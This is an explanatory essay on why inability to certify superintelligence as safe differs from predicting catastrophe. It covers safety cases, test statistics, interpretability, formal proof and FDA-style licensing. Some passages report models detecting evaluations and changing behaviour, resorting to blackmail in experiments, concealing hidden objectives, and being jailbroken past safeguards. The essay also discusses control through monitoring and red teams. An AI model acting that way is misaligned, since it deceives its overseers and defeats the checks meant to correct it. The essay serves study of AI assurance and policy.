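# Inability to certify AI safety versus predicting that AI will be unsafe

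## The two claims and how they differ

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build one in the coming decade, according to the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 public call for a prohibition quoted in *The perpetual technological cage*. People who want to stop or delay this work tend to argue either that nobody can currently show that a superintelligence would be safe, or that it would probably cause a catastrophe. People often conflate these two claims, but the evidence for them differs, and a person can think catastrophe unlikely while accepting that nobody can show safety.

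The distinction already exists in ordinary engineering. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a 2023 forum post, the risk researcher David Manheim used the example of a metal rod. A manufacturer might rate a rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range. Engineers can test all of this, and a rod that passes for one application may fail for another. A commenter on the post adapted the example to compare two cases. In the first, a rod used in a car meets the safety standard for that part. In the second, the same rod is used, but no such standard exists. The car is equally safe in both cases because the metal is the same, but fitting the rod without a standard is less wise because the builder has much less reason to think it will hold.

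### Terms

Assurance is justified confidence, which others can check, that a system's risk is below a stated level. A developer's private certainty is therefore not assurance. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines the term similarly, as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without introducing unacceptable risks. Assurance is also different from safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses the word for an auditor's confidence in any conclusion, and notes that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

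The "stated level" in the definition is a risk threshold, the highest probability of a stated harm that a rule allows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For AI, *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) suggests one in 100,000 as a possible threshold for systems escaping human control, but only as an illustration.

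Two further terms come from law. The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is lacking. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the claim to be accepted. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) summarises Prakken and Sartor's account, in which the burden of persuasion determines both who must prove a proposition and what standard the proof must meet. These are still separate choices. The prosecutor bears the burden in a murder trial, but that alone does not settle whether a DNA match outweighs an alibi. Standards vary in engineering too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels, from a check of a few weeks in which auditors largely take a company's statements at face value to continuous verification meant to catch deliberate deception.

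Much of the dispute over AI risk is about who bears the burden of proof. Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), places it on developers, who must show that their technology is safe at deployment and throughout its operation. The investor Marc Andreessen places it on those who warn of catastrophe. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary and therefore requires extraordinary proof. The two demands are compatible because predicting a catastrophe and declaring a system safe are different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

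### What each claim asserts

The assurance claim is that no one can currently show, to an agreed standard, that a superintelligence would be safe. It is about the state of human knowledge, and one sound demonstration of safety would refute it. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, makes a version of this claim in passing: "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Wasil and colleagues use "affirmative safety" to mean a positive case that a developer's activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds.

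The forecast claim is that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause catastrophe. Because it predicts what such a system would do, it needs premises about goals, capabilities and the failure of countermeasures. Its best-known defenders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, hold a version in which catastrophe is nearly certain. "Probably" means more likely than not, so the forecast claim is much stronger than the common remark that superintelligence "poses an existential risk". As *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains, a risk in that sense is only a nonzero probability that something will go wrong.

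A person can reject the forecast claim and still be far from calling the system safe. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 per cent. Someone who applies the lower figure to superintelligence rejects the forecast claim, since on that estimate things will probably go well. But 10 per cent is ten thousand times the illustrative threshold of one in 100,000.

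People can easily move from one claim to the other within a sentence or two. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement of the Statement on Superintelligence, quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who first speaks of machines "that nobody knows how to control" and then calls creating them "unacceptably dangerous". The step may be justified, but it needs a further premise, either about how likely harm is or about how much ignorance is tolerable.

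### Why the implication runs one way

A well-founded forecast of catastrophe implies that no sound demonstration of safety exists on the same evidence. A little arithmetic makes this plain. Suppose someone shows, with confidence *s*, that a system's chance of causing catastrophe is below a threshold *t*. If the showing is right, the chance is at most *t*. If it is wrong, the chance could be anything up to certainty. On that evidence the overall probability of catastrophe is therefore at most

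*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*).

With *t* at one in 100,000 and *s* at 99 per cent, this comes to about 1 per cent, so anyone who accepts the demonstration cannot also put the probability of catastrophe above one half. Conversely, if the evidence supports a probability of catastrophe above one half, it supports no more than about 50 per cent confidence that the risk is below the threshold, which is too little to count as a demonstration.

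Nearly all of that 1 per cent comes from doubt about the demonstration, and almost none from the threshold. A strict threshold is therefore much less strict than it looks if the standard of proof is lax. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) separates the two for this reason. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It generally ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, and the decision-maker still has to judge how much confidence the claim deserves.

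Failure to meet a safety standard, by contrast, does not imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Suppose a rule requires 99 per cent confidence that the risk of catastrophe is below one in 100,000, but the evidence for a system supports only 90 per cent confidence. If the risk in the remaining 10 per cent of cases is one in 1,000, the overall probability is at most about one in 9,000. If the risk in those cases is nine in ten, the overall probability is about 9 per cent. With still weaker evidence, it could exceed one half, yet the system fails the same rule each time. Similarly, an acquittal means that the prosecution did not meet its standard of proof, which does not establish that the accused is innocent.

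Three combinations of the claims are coherent.

| Position | Can anyone show that it would be safe? | Would it probably cause catastrophe? | What the holder has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims | No | Yes | Grounds for a probability above one half |
| Assurance claim only | No | No, or no opinion | Grounds for thinking that no existing demonstration meets the standard |
| Neither claim | Yes | No | The demonstration |

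The position in the bottom row needs more support than people who hold it tend to notice. Andreessen's argument, if it succeeds, rebuts the forecast claim, but it doesn't demonstrate safety, so by itself it supports only the middle row. Manheim criticizes the same gap when he says that people outside AI safety often use "safe" to mean roughly that nobody has convinced them the system will fail and hurt anyone. This is the hasty pessimist's error in reverse, because it treats the lack of a convincing forecast of harm as a demonstration of safety.

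In a fourth possible combination, a superintelligence would probably cause catastrophe and yet somebody can show that it would be safe. The inequality rules this out for a single system on a single body of evidence, so a person can seem to hold this position only by leaving the standard or the system vague. The person may have a poor standard in mind. The commenter who altered the rod example observed that passing a standard guarantees nothing unless the standard is reasonable, and a forecaster could consistently say that a system has passed every agreed test and will kill people anyway. But that forecaster thinks the tests are unsound, and so agrees that no sound demonstration exists. Alternatively, the person may have two systems in mind, one built with present methods and another of a different design that comes with a proof. These need separate verdicts, each of which falls into one of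 the three rows.

### Three strengths of the assurance claim

The assurance claim itself comes in weaker and stronger versions, and much depends on which one a speaker intends.

The weakest claim is that there is no mathematical proof that a superintelligence would be safe. This is very likely true, but the same is true of almost everything. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address to software engineers, Shaw (2026) describes full proof of correctness as usually impractical, and sometimes impossible, even for conventional programs. Engineers work until the result is good enough for its purpose. She thinks generative AI makes the problem worse because its statistical foundation limits any assurance to statements of probability. Wasil and colleagues likewise found few examples of formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. Still, aviation regulators ask for a one-in-a-billion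 chance of failure, not zero, so an objection to superintelligence based only on the lack of a proof would also rule out every airliner.

Even a proof that a program meets its requirements may not show that the system is safe. Shaw retells an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant software values such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, and the reactor overheated. The programmers could have proved that the program met the requirement as they understood it, and the reactor would still have overheated.

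The version of the claim that matters most in policy is that no one can show an AI system is safe to an agreed standard. This can be true for two reasons. The first is that nobody has agreed on a standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds something like this among AI developers. Most express the limits of acceptable risk as capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra precautions, and do not state how likely or how severe a harm they would accept. Many also measure the risk that a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. The second reason is that no available evidence would meet any reasonable standard, even if everyone agreed on one. Koessler and colleagues called existing estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable", which suggests that a committee could set a numerical limit on risk without anyone being able to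 tell whether a system meets it. The second reason is more serious because a committee can settle on a standard, but getting the evidence requires research.

Shaw proposes that the standard should require more confidence as the consequences of failure and the degree of automation increase, since automation makes a human less likely to notice a developing problem and step in. A superintelligence would be at the extreme of both.

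The strongest version of the inability claim is that no one could show safety even in principle. The actor Stephen Fry comes close to this in Hardin's announcement when he says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. But the definition covers only performance at cognitive tasks, not whether humans could understand or control the system. A claim of impossibility needs its own argument, and the failure to demonstrate safety so far is weak support for it. If the claim were true, a rule that waits for a demonstration would amount to a permanent ban. It still would not follow that AI will be unsafe, because a system might be harmless even if nobody could ever establish that it was.

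### Whether "safe" means anything without a standard

Manheim's own argument goes further than the claim that safety is unproven. He reasons that verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, so there must be requirements it could fail to meet. For example, a rod fails if it bends under its rated load. Language models, he says, have nothing like a specification of what they must and must not do, and testers can only check for known failure modes. The textbook chapter *Safety* also says that machine-learned models lack meaningful functional specifications, and that it may be unclear what correctness would even mean for them. Manheim concludes that without a standard it is meaningless to talk of verifying a model's safety, and that a model released without a stated safe use and a passed test "is an unsafe model".

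The commenter's reply about the rod responded to this last step. If the rod is equally safe with and without the standard, then "any model without safety standards is unsafe" is misleading, and likely to put off the people who need persuading. Another commenter pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, though no explicit standard for this exists, and added that some things are safe and others unsafe despite our ignorance. Manheim accepted the distinction and suggested a longer title, roughly that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without being able to say what being unsafe in that respect would be. This seems right, and it concerns what people may assert, whereas the original wording treated missing assurance as a property of the machine.

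A third participant thought standards for AI were both impossible and unnecessary, since industries with standards drift into failure anyway. Manheim replied that this shows that standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary.

In response to Manheim's argument, one commenter remarked that if a superintelligent system killed 99 per cent of life on earth over ten years, almost everyone would call it unsafe without further specification. Manheim agreed that this is a concrete way of being unsafe. The lack of a specification is a real obstacle for everyday chatbots, because people disagree about which outputs count as harm. The requirement is clear enough for catastrophe, but it is hard to find a test that would show whether a system meets it before anyone runs the system.

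## Why no one can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe

To show that a superintelligence would be safe, a developer would have to state exactly what the system will not do and give an outsider good reason to believe it. Builders of nuclear reactors do this with a safety case. Researchers have sketched safety cases for AI too, and they have some idea of how to support one for a model of limited ability. For a superintelligence, the difficulty begins when the developer has to connect the evidence to the claim.

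### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, assurance mostly meant following set design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach, because a developer could follow every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

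The developer first states a claim and its scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use online. The claim covers only that form of access, and it expires after a year. The sketch allows for the improvement expected during that year from better prompts and supporting software, after which the developer must write a new case.

The sketch then sets a threshold, under which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, uses a much looser example, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment period.

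The developer then gathers evidence, which for the imaginary model includes expert opinion on which abilities would be dangerous, test results, and reports from red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The case also needs an argument connecting this evidence to the claim, which here is that experts have identified the abilities a model would need to cause such an event, that tests would reveal those abilities if the model had them, and that the tests found none. Any of these premises can be false even if the others are true. The experts may have missed a way the model could cause a disaster, or the testers may not have got the model to show everything it can do.

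An independent assessor therefore examines the argument and repeats some of the tests before anyone decides on release. Without this step, the decision would rest only on the developer's private confidence. Buhl and colleagues do not claim their sketch would be sound, even for near-term systems.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds. The sketch uses an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. This kind is the easiest to support, but it cannot be made for a superintelligence, because people can cause catastrophes and a superintelligence would be far more capable than people.

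A developer could instead argue from control, claiming that monitoring and restrictions stop the system from doing great harm even if it is capable of it. This claim is supported if a red team, assuming that the system will do its best to get around the restrictions, looks for ways to do so and finds none that work. Clymer and colleagues point out that the red team must be roughly as good at finding such strategies as the AI system itself. Human testers may be good enough when the system is weak, but not when it greatly outperforms them, unless they have help. If they use other AI systems for that help, the developer also has to argue that those systems are reliable.

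An argument from trustworthiness is that the system could get around its restrictions but won't, because it has behaved as intended in a wide range of tests and will continue to do so. An argument from deference is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe. But somebody must first show that the advisers are trustworthy, which again depends on tests. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they extend to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three.

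### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per hour and the hours are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have produced so clean a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about

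3 / *n*.

If a system runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, a little over a year of continuous running, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 per hour at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a billion per hour, the aviation figure for catastrophic failures, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. At 99 per cent confidence, it would take 4.6 billion hours.

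Even these figures make the method look better than it is. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a billion per hour would have only a 5 per cent chance of running for 3 billion hours without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, a system would need to be much better than the rule requires. At one failure in 10 billion hours, it would pass about three times in four.

The test is also poor at telling good systems from bad ones. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 hours gets through 10,000 hours without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, and one that fails on average once in a billion hours does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing a run without failures would afterwards be only about 52 per cent confident of having the better one. Yet with 10,000 copies of each running day and night, a copy of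 the worse system would fail about every ten hours, and a copy of the better one about every eleven years.

After the test, both systems have the same bound of 3 in 10,000 per hour, so a rule that requires one in a billion rejects both. The better system meets that threshold and is rejected only because the test was far too short to show it.

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that they began to work on it because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours or cycles. Their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that anyone who sets a numerical requirement also needs a rigorous demonstration that the product meets it, which developers of the most critical software did not usually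 supply. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still judged it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, although *Design for Validation* quotes the authority's head of avionics as admitting that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

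Testing the parts of a system separately can take less time than testing the whole, but the results give a failure rate for the whole only if we know how the parts' failures are related. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails only when both fail in the same hour, multiplying the rates gives one system failure in 10 billion hours. About 300,000 hours without a failure would support the figure for each program. But the multiplication assumes that the programs fail independently, and programmers who work on the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Checking the assumption directly requires observing how often both programs fail together, and showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours takes the same 3 billion hours as before.

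AI developers face this difficulty when they combine several safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, but that layers of them can protect much better than any one alone. This is surely right, but it doesn't mean that anyone can multiply the layers' failure rates to get an overall failure rate, because the layers may not fail independently. A monitoring system trained on much the same data as the model it monitors may share the model's blind spots, and a determined attacker will look for an attack that gets past every layer.

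Running many copies at once also helps less than it seems to. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months, but if a million copies will also run in public use, the relevant rate is how often any of them fails. When *N* copies run without failure for *T* hours, the bound for each copy is 3/(*NT*) per hour. The bound for the whole fleet is *N* times that, or 3/*T*, which does not depend on the number of copies. Four months without a failure are therefore compatible with an average of three failures across the fleet in the next four months.

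Modest reliability targets are still achievable. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. Three thousand trials without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below one in 1,000. For catastrophes, however, even Clymer and colleagues' loose threshold would require 3,000 independent deployments without one, and the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would require 30 million years without one.

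### Why advanced AI is harder to test than other software

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the test resembles real use and that the system does not behave differently because it is being tested. Both assumptions are roughly true for a program that controls an engine. If they fail, a longer test may be no better than a short one.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. Suppose one model has a hidden objective, meaning one that its developers did not intend and do not know about, and conceals it perfectly, while another model has none. An observer who starts out undecided about which is which will be exactly as undecided after a million tests. In the earlier example of the two failure rates, by contrast,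 about 460,000 hours without a failure would bring an undecided observer to 99 per cent confidence in the better system.

Perfect concealment is a strong assumption, but part of it is already realistic. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, quote the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as finding that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour. Current models do not hide everything, though. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which testers saw models from several developers resort to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their situation. A model's ability to recognise a test makes a good result less reassuring, which supports the assurance claim. But it doesn't imply a hidden objective, so the forecast claim would need evidence about the model's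 objectives or its behaviour when nobody is testing it.

A second difficulty is that no superintelligence exists, so every test so far has been of a weaker system. Clymer and colleagues use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of evaluation and those of deployment. Their example is that users may collectively put more effort than the evaluators did into jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A large gain in ability could be a much greater shift. A model with no prospect of overpowering its developers has little to gain from trying, so one would expect it to behave well whether or not it would try if it had a real chance. Developers can increase ability in small steps and test at each one, which is sensible and will catch any disposition that changes gradually. But earlier results are least informative about the most important step,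 the one to a system that could overpower its developers.

Testers also cannot sample the failure they care about. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail by running them, but nobody can release a superintelligence repeatedly and count the catastrophes. Testers instead use proxy tasks in closed settings where the catastrophe can't occur, and they have to assume that the results predict whether it would occur after release. They may also miss what Clymer and colleagues call "black swans", inputs that make a system misbehave catastrophically and are rare enough to escape evaluation but common enough to turn up in use. An input that occurs once in a billion conversations has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a million test conversations, but it would turn up about once a week in a service that handles a billion conversations a week.

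Testing is much better at exposing high failure rates than at ruling out low ones. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time, and that one crowd-sourced study collected over 60,000 successful attacks. A few hundred trials are enough to show that a safeguard fails half the time, but a developer who finds no failures in that many trials can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

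### Fragile assurance and the faults of current safety cases

Seth and Sankarapu call assurance fragile if an independent party cannot reproducibly check the safety claim under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true and useful. They argue that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some ability, or to put bounds on its bias, but not enough to show that it has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive.

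They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents to find out how far official rules depend on fragile assurance. For each document, they recorded what it requires, what would have to be true inside the model for the requirement to make sense, what evidence it accepts, and how much access to the model that evidence requires. They ranked access on five levels, which were questioning the model, reading its documentation, partial access to its internals, full access to its weights and training, and inspection by state bodies. They then compared the access each document called for with what outside evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation METR, routinely received under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. A document was rated green if outsiders could already do the checking, amber if they could do part of it or could do it under better access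 arrangements, and red if the necessary access was not in use at scale.

The table has three red entries (four according to the text), sixteen amber and one unrated. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green, because behavioural tests can settle most of its claims.

The ratings deserve less weight than the argument about hidden properties. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 documents against the primary text, and they acknowledge that their method mixes description with judgement. Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 have the same recorded level of access, yet one is rated amber and the other red, so the difference must come from their reading of what each law implicitly claims. Their overall finding, that every document has at least one claim outside verifiers cannot check, survived when they changed the most disputable ratings. But that result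 is close to guaranteed once one accepts that behaviour cannot reveal a hidden objective and then reads a claim about hidden objectives into the laws. A better test of their view would be whether evaluators can routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position substantially if that happened.

A more ordinary obstacle is that companies withhold information independent assessors would need. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the model independently. Even so, key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, many of the evaluations relied on internal methods, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims. Vishwarupe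 and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure available at the time. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed test for help with biological weapons is dangerous to publish. They propose confidential review for such material and, where even that is impossible, a weaker safety claim. A company could remove this obstacle by opening its files to qualified reviewers, but they would still face all the difficulties described above.

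Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, mainly criticize AI researchers for building safety cases that treat safety as a question for the moment of deployment. In these cases, the developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem, and argues that it is safe to release. Aircraft engines are safe, they say, because engineers made careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing an engine by firing birds at it is only one step in the argument for its safety. The statistics of fault-free testing support their criticism, because a case that rests on having found no faults is only as strong as the search for them.

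Feakins and colleagues also make several narrower criticisms. In one published sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another proposal divides the safety case by stage, with a separate case for pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), although decisions at one stage affect the others. The literature is also unclear about what counts as a hazard. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when it threatens billions of dollars of damage, or only in a superintelligent system that is scheming, and they ask who decides. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already wanted to do.

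This is partly a dispute over how to use the borrowed term "safety case". Feakins and colleagues criticise Buhl and colleagues, but give them some credit for describing the safety case as a living document that developers should begin during design. Their stronger criticism is that AI safety cases have neglected the evidence that good design decisions provide. For a superintelligence, though, that evidence would be hard to interpret. An engine designer can calculate what a thicker blade will do, whereas AI developers choose the data and the training procedure but, as Buhl and colleagues say, lack a mechanistic understanding of the systems that result. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar point about aviation and medical devices, where engineers know the failure modes fairly well and physics or chemistry limits the conditions of use.

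Feakins and colleagues also point out that the usual way of scoring risk, by combining probability with severity, doesn't work for extreme harms, because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe counts as an effectively infinite risk. They turn to the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This principle sets how much effort a developer owes, but it can't show that a system is safe, because a risk may be as low as practicable and still be very high. For that reason, as Buhl and colleagues explain, other industries commonly apply the principle only to risks below a maximum permitted level.

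### Evidence from inside the model

A hidden objective that doesn't show in a model's behaviour might still be detectable inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside evaluators should use three kinds of internal evidence together. The first comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier used to detect signs of a concept, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and observe how the output changes, which helps show what that part does. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training to see whether the training produced a given feature.

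Some results are promising. In one study, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. In a blind exercise on models with hidden objectives, teams with interpretability tools clearly did better than the team without access to the data. Both results depended on access that outside evaluators do not normally have.

A probe that catches 99 per cent of deceptive responses still misses one in 100, which is a long way from one in 100,000. Researchers can also validate a probe only on deception they already know about, so they would need a reason to think that a far more capable system represents deception in the same way. A related worry, which Seth and Sankarapu regard as the strongest objection to their proposal, is that it might replace fragile evidence about behaviour with fragile evidence about mechanisms. They would require agreement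 among the three methods and, if these prove unreliable, narrow what developers may claim. They think that probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible now in secure facilities for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching is not feasible for models above about 405 billion.

### Formal verification

Some researchers hope to go further and replace testing with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

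A proof of safety is attractive because it would offer a guarantee that no amount of testing can offer for a superintelligence. It would cover every case within its assumptions, including dangerous inputs too rare to appear in a test. It would hold even if the system had a hidden objective, provided that the proof ruled out every action by which the system could do unacceptable harm.

The main objection is that a proof can only be about the world model, which is a mathematical description, and not about the world itself. NASA's engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They could prove that the design would behave correctly for every permitted input, but not that the rover would land safely or that no transistor would fail during the descent.

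The systems that matter for AI risk are much harder to model than a landing computer. If the specification forbids an AI system to design a dangerous virus, the verifier would need a model that predicts which genetic sequences harm people, which requires modelling how an unfamiliar virus behaves in a human body. In 2022, researchers made an advance by simulating 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes. A human body has tens of trillions of far more complicated cells, and the model would also need data on their initial state. A world model that avoids this detail by treating every unfamiliar sequence as dangerous might be sound, but using it would rule out most useful biology.

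A proof that a system meets its specification is no help if the specification omits something important, as Leveson's reactor example illustrated. Someone must also check that the machine as built matches the one described in the proof, with no secret back door or faulty component. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods will work for large general-purpose neural networks at all, given long-standing concerns about their practicality even for more modest software.

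Supporters reply that engineers can design systems from the start so that proofs about them are possible, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary neural network, and that AI can do much of the work of finding the proofs. They also point out that physicists know the basic laws that govern everyday matter, and that every branch of engineering has working models based on those laws. The point about design is sound. Better automated provers will help with the verifier, but less with the specification and the world model, where the question is whether the mathematics describes the right thing.

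The formula in the previous section shows that the bound on the overall risk depends mostly on how far the assessor can trust the demonstration. A proof removes doubt about the reasoning but not about the premises, so it is most useful when the premises are simple, such as when showing that software keeps one program from reading another's memory. Such proofs could strengthen a control argument, but they would not cover what a superintelligence might persuade its operators to do.

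### Whether anyone could show it even in principle

Some people think these obstacles are permanent. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy writes that sufficient safety and security may not be obtainable for complex software "even in principle". His immediate grounds are the poor security of ordinary software and internet-connected devices, and the licence agreements in which vendors disclaim all responsibility for their products. These are good reasons to expect careless work from software companies when customers will accept unreliable products, but a claim about what is possible in principle needs a different kind of support.

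He also argues that nothing could be done about someone who deliberately builds a malevolent AI. If so, some superintelligences would be unsafe however successful safety research was. That would be a serious obstacle to preventing catastrophe, but it wouldn't rule out showing that a particular superintelligence is safe, just as an engineer can certify a boiler even though other people can build bombs.

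The theory of computation supplies a more rigorous argument. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Never causes a catastrophe" looks like such a property, so the theorem seems to rule out a procedure that correctly classifies every AI system as safe or unsafe. It still allows proofs about particular programs, which programmers produce routinely. A regulator could therefore accept only systems that come with a valid proof of safety and reject all others, including many harmless ones. This policy would sometimes be too strict, but it would not require solving the general problem.

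Another argument is that humans cannot predict what a much more intelligent system will do. This is plausible for its particular choices, but people can be sure of some facts about a system without predicting its choices. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong engine's moves but can be confident that they will be legal, because the program that runs the game rejects illegal ones. No set of rules defines safety in the world as completely as the rules of chess define legal moves, and a superintelligence might find actions that its designers did not know were possible. This makes safety much harder to show, but the difficulty is again how to build an adequate world model, and the argument does not prove that no adequate model can exist.

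Assurance doesn't require certainty, so to prove it impossible, someone would have to show that no design for a superintelligence could ever come with evidence strong enough to meet a reasonable standard. Rice's theorem doesn't show this. It also gives no reason for optimism, because a regulator who rejects every program without a proof of safety may end up rejecting every program capable enough to count as superintelligent.

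## How licensing refuses products that have not been shown safe

Under a licensing law, nobody may sell or operate a product until an authority accepts the evidence that it is safe. The authority can refuse without believing that the product is dangerous. Some refused products will therefore be harmless, and legislatures have accepted this in several industries. The clearest example is American drug law, which also inspired proposals for an "FDA for AI".

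### The grounds for refusing a drug

Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to market a new drug without an approved application. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the application, and subsection (d) lists the grounds on which it must refuse. Four of them concern the drug's safety in the use proposed on its label:

- The company has not done adequate tests, by all methods reasonably applicable, to show whether the drug is safe.
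- The results show that the drug is unsafe.
- The results do not show that the drug is safe.
- The FDA has insufficient information to determine whether the drug is safe.

Only the second ground requires the FDA to conclude that the drug is unsafe. The others concern the evidence. A company can fail on them because it skipped a test, because it did every test and got ambiguous results, or because no available method is good enough to answer the question. A developer of superintelligence could easily be in that last position.

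If none of the statutory grounds applies, the FDA must approve the drug, so a reviewer cannot refuse it because of general unease. The agency can also vary how much evidence it demands. Under *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the regulation that applies these grounds to new drug applications, the FDA judges safety and effectiveness differently when a drug treats a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness. A dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill, but the company still bears the burden of proof.

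The FDA can keep a doubtful drug off the market much more easily than it can remove one already on sale. It must withdraw approval if evidence shows that the drug is unsafe, or if new evidence means the drug is "not shown to be safe." But the agency needs that new evidence, and it must first offer the company a hearing unless there is an imminent hazard to public health.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

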